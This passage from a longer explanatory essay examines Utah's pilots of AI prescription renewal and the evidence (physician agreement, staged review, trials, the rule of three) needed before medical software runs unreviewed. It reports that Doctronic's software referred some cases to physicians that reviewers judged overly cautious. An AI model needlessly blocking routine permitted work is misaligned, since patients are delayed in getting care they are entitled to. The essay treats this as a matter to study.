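Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, including some psychiatric drugs and birth control. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose, and Doctronic left out controlled substances and injections. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software then checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to Becker's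 Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, the Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

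The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the drug list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, the company must insure itself against harm caused by the AI, and injured patients keep their right to sue. Ruth would have none of these safeguards when using a consumer chatbot's forecast.

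Early news reports described the renewals as happening without a doctor, but in August the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, which work out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Per 100 requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | The first physician agreed with 66. Neither of two physicians agreed with 2 |
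| Pass to a physician | 28 | Appropriate in 19, overly cautious in 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. The figure rises to 97% if approval from either of two physicians is enough, but that count is lenient because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

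The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers' agreement also doesn't show that patients had good outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately.

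Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That would be reasonable if the physicians are right about those cases. But the tuned software would approve renewals for patients whom the tested version referred to a doctor, so the company would need new evidence about those patients.

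The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in April for the program's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before it began. The state kept the program and set up a working group with the board.

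The board compared the software with a careful reassessment, while Doctronic compared it with ordinary practice. Doctronic's proposal said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also compared the software's access to records with the information clinicians use for ordinary renewals. If ordinary practice is as cursory as Doctronic says, the software could be safer than current care and still fall short of the board's standard.

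Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah sensibly expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the software alongside how often human reviewers disagree with each other. The state told the licensing board that the two rates were about the same for Doctronic. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong, so the state would still need to track patients' health.

### The pilots that followed

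Legion Health's pilot covers refills of psychiatric drugs and has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, agreement must exceed 98% in the first 250 requests, which a physician must check beforehand. That allows at most four disagreements. Agreement must exceed 99% in the next 1,000 requests, which physicians check afterwards, allowing at most nine. Neither of Doctronic's agreement figures would meet the 98% mark, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

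Nolla Health went further on October 5, when it began offering new prescriptions written by software. The service covers eight creams and gels for acne in adults. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and checks those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before it won approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

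Acne cream is a good first case for removing the clinician, because the most likely harms are redness and peeling, which patients can see and respond to by stopping the cream. False reassurance about a heart attack is far harder to notice or undo. The state says it requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and its pilots have excluded emergencies and unstable patients. A good safety record with acne would therefore be little evidence that a forecast about chest pressure is safe.

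Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will refill prescriptions for stable adults with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both pilots start with review by licensed professionals. Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk situations, according to Fortune (2026).

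### A ladder of evidence

Developers could collect evidence for an unreviewed forecast in five stages, each of which answers a question that the stage before it leaves open.

| Stage | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on old records | Whether forecasts matched past outcomes | Whether they hold elsewhere |
| Test at outside hospitals | Whether ranking and calibration survive a change of patients | Whether they hold with today's data and patients |
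| Silent running | How accurate live forecasts are when nobody sees them | How people react to them |
| Supervised use | What clinicians change, and how patients respond | What happens without the clinician |
| Randomized trial on outcomes | Whether people who get forecasts do better | How common very rare harms are |

Most of the forecasting studies described earlier stopped at the first or second stage. Silent running would be unusually hard for a consumer chatbot. The company would have to compute a forecast in the background, give the patient only general advice, and find out later what happened to her. It would also need a plan for alarming forecasts, because it could hardly justify withholding a 40% risk of a heart attack from a patient for the sake of a study.

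Google's AMIE, which holds diagnostic conversations, has been used with patients under supervision. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports a study in which clinicians watched AMIE talk with 98 patients before their appointments. They never had to stop a conversation for safety, but they flagged one invented statement and clarified information in five cases. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care. The study therefore tested history-taking and diagnosis without the patients most likely to be harmed by a wrong answer.

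Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials with real patients. The FDA has suggested that not every device would need such a trial. But there seems to be no adequate substitute for one when patients use urgent forecasts without a clinician.

A good trial would compare all three positions by randomly assigning people who ask for a forecast to receive it immediately, receive it after a clinician's review, or rely on their usual sources. Researchers would count deaths, emergency admissions and needless visits in each group, with separate results for people who can and can't easily see a doctor. If Wachter is right, people with no doctor should do better with an immediate forecast than with their usual sources. If review is worth the wait, the reviewed group should do better than the group that received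 forecasts immediately.

Such a trial would need about 10,800 people per group, or 32,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1.5%. The randomized trial at Penda's clinics in Kenya enrolled 9,691. Distinguishing a harm that affects 2 in 10,000 people from one that affects 1 in 10,000 would require about 235,000 per group. Trials can therefore measure common benefits and harms, but rare harms will usually show up only after release.

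### The rule of three

If a model causes no serious harm in *n* independent uses, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each use has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

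| Uses, all without serious harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 98 (the AMIE study) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use Doctronic's system in its first year. A perfect record in 1,250 cases wouldn't be enough to rule out a serious-harm rate of 0.24%, which would mean 48 people seriously harmed among 20,000 patients. The true rate may well be far lower.

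30,000 uses are enough only if someone checks every one and no harm occurs. If physicians review 10% of cases, the company needs 300,000 uses to have 30,000 reviewed. If only half of all harms are detected, it needs 60,000 fully monitored uses. A single serious harm raises the requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000. A major update to the model may mean starting the count again. The absence of harm in healthy young users is weak evidence that the model is safe for frail ones.

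Counting all uses of a forecast can also hide how often the software gives false reassurance, because only people who will have the event can be falsely reassured. At a base rate of 1%, 30,000 users include about 300 such people. Even if the software warned all 300, it could still plausibly miss up to 1% of future cases.

Whether a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on the benefit. If a trial showed that immediate forecasts prevent 20 deaths per 10,000 users, many patients would accept one death caused by a wrong forecast. Few would accept that risk if the only benefit were a saved phone call. The trial and the count of rare harms are therefore both necessary, and developers should state the acceptable rate before they see the results.

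Large chatbot companies could quickly find enough users. In early 2026, more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT health questions each week, according to an OpenAI figure that Liu and Liu cite. If one in 1,000 of them asked for a forecast, the company would have 30,000 people in less than a day. It would then have to find out what happened to all of them, including those who never came back. For a ten-year forecast like Ruth's, it would have to follow them until 2036.
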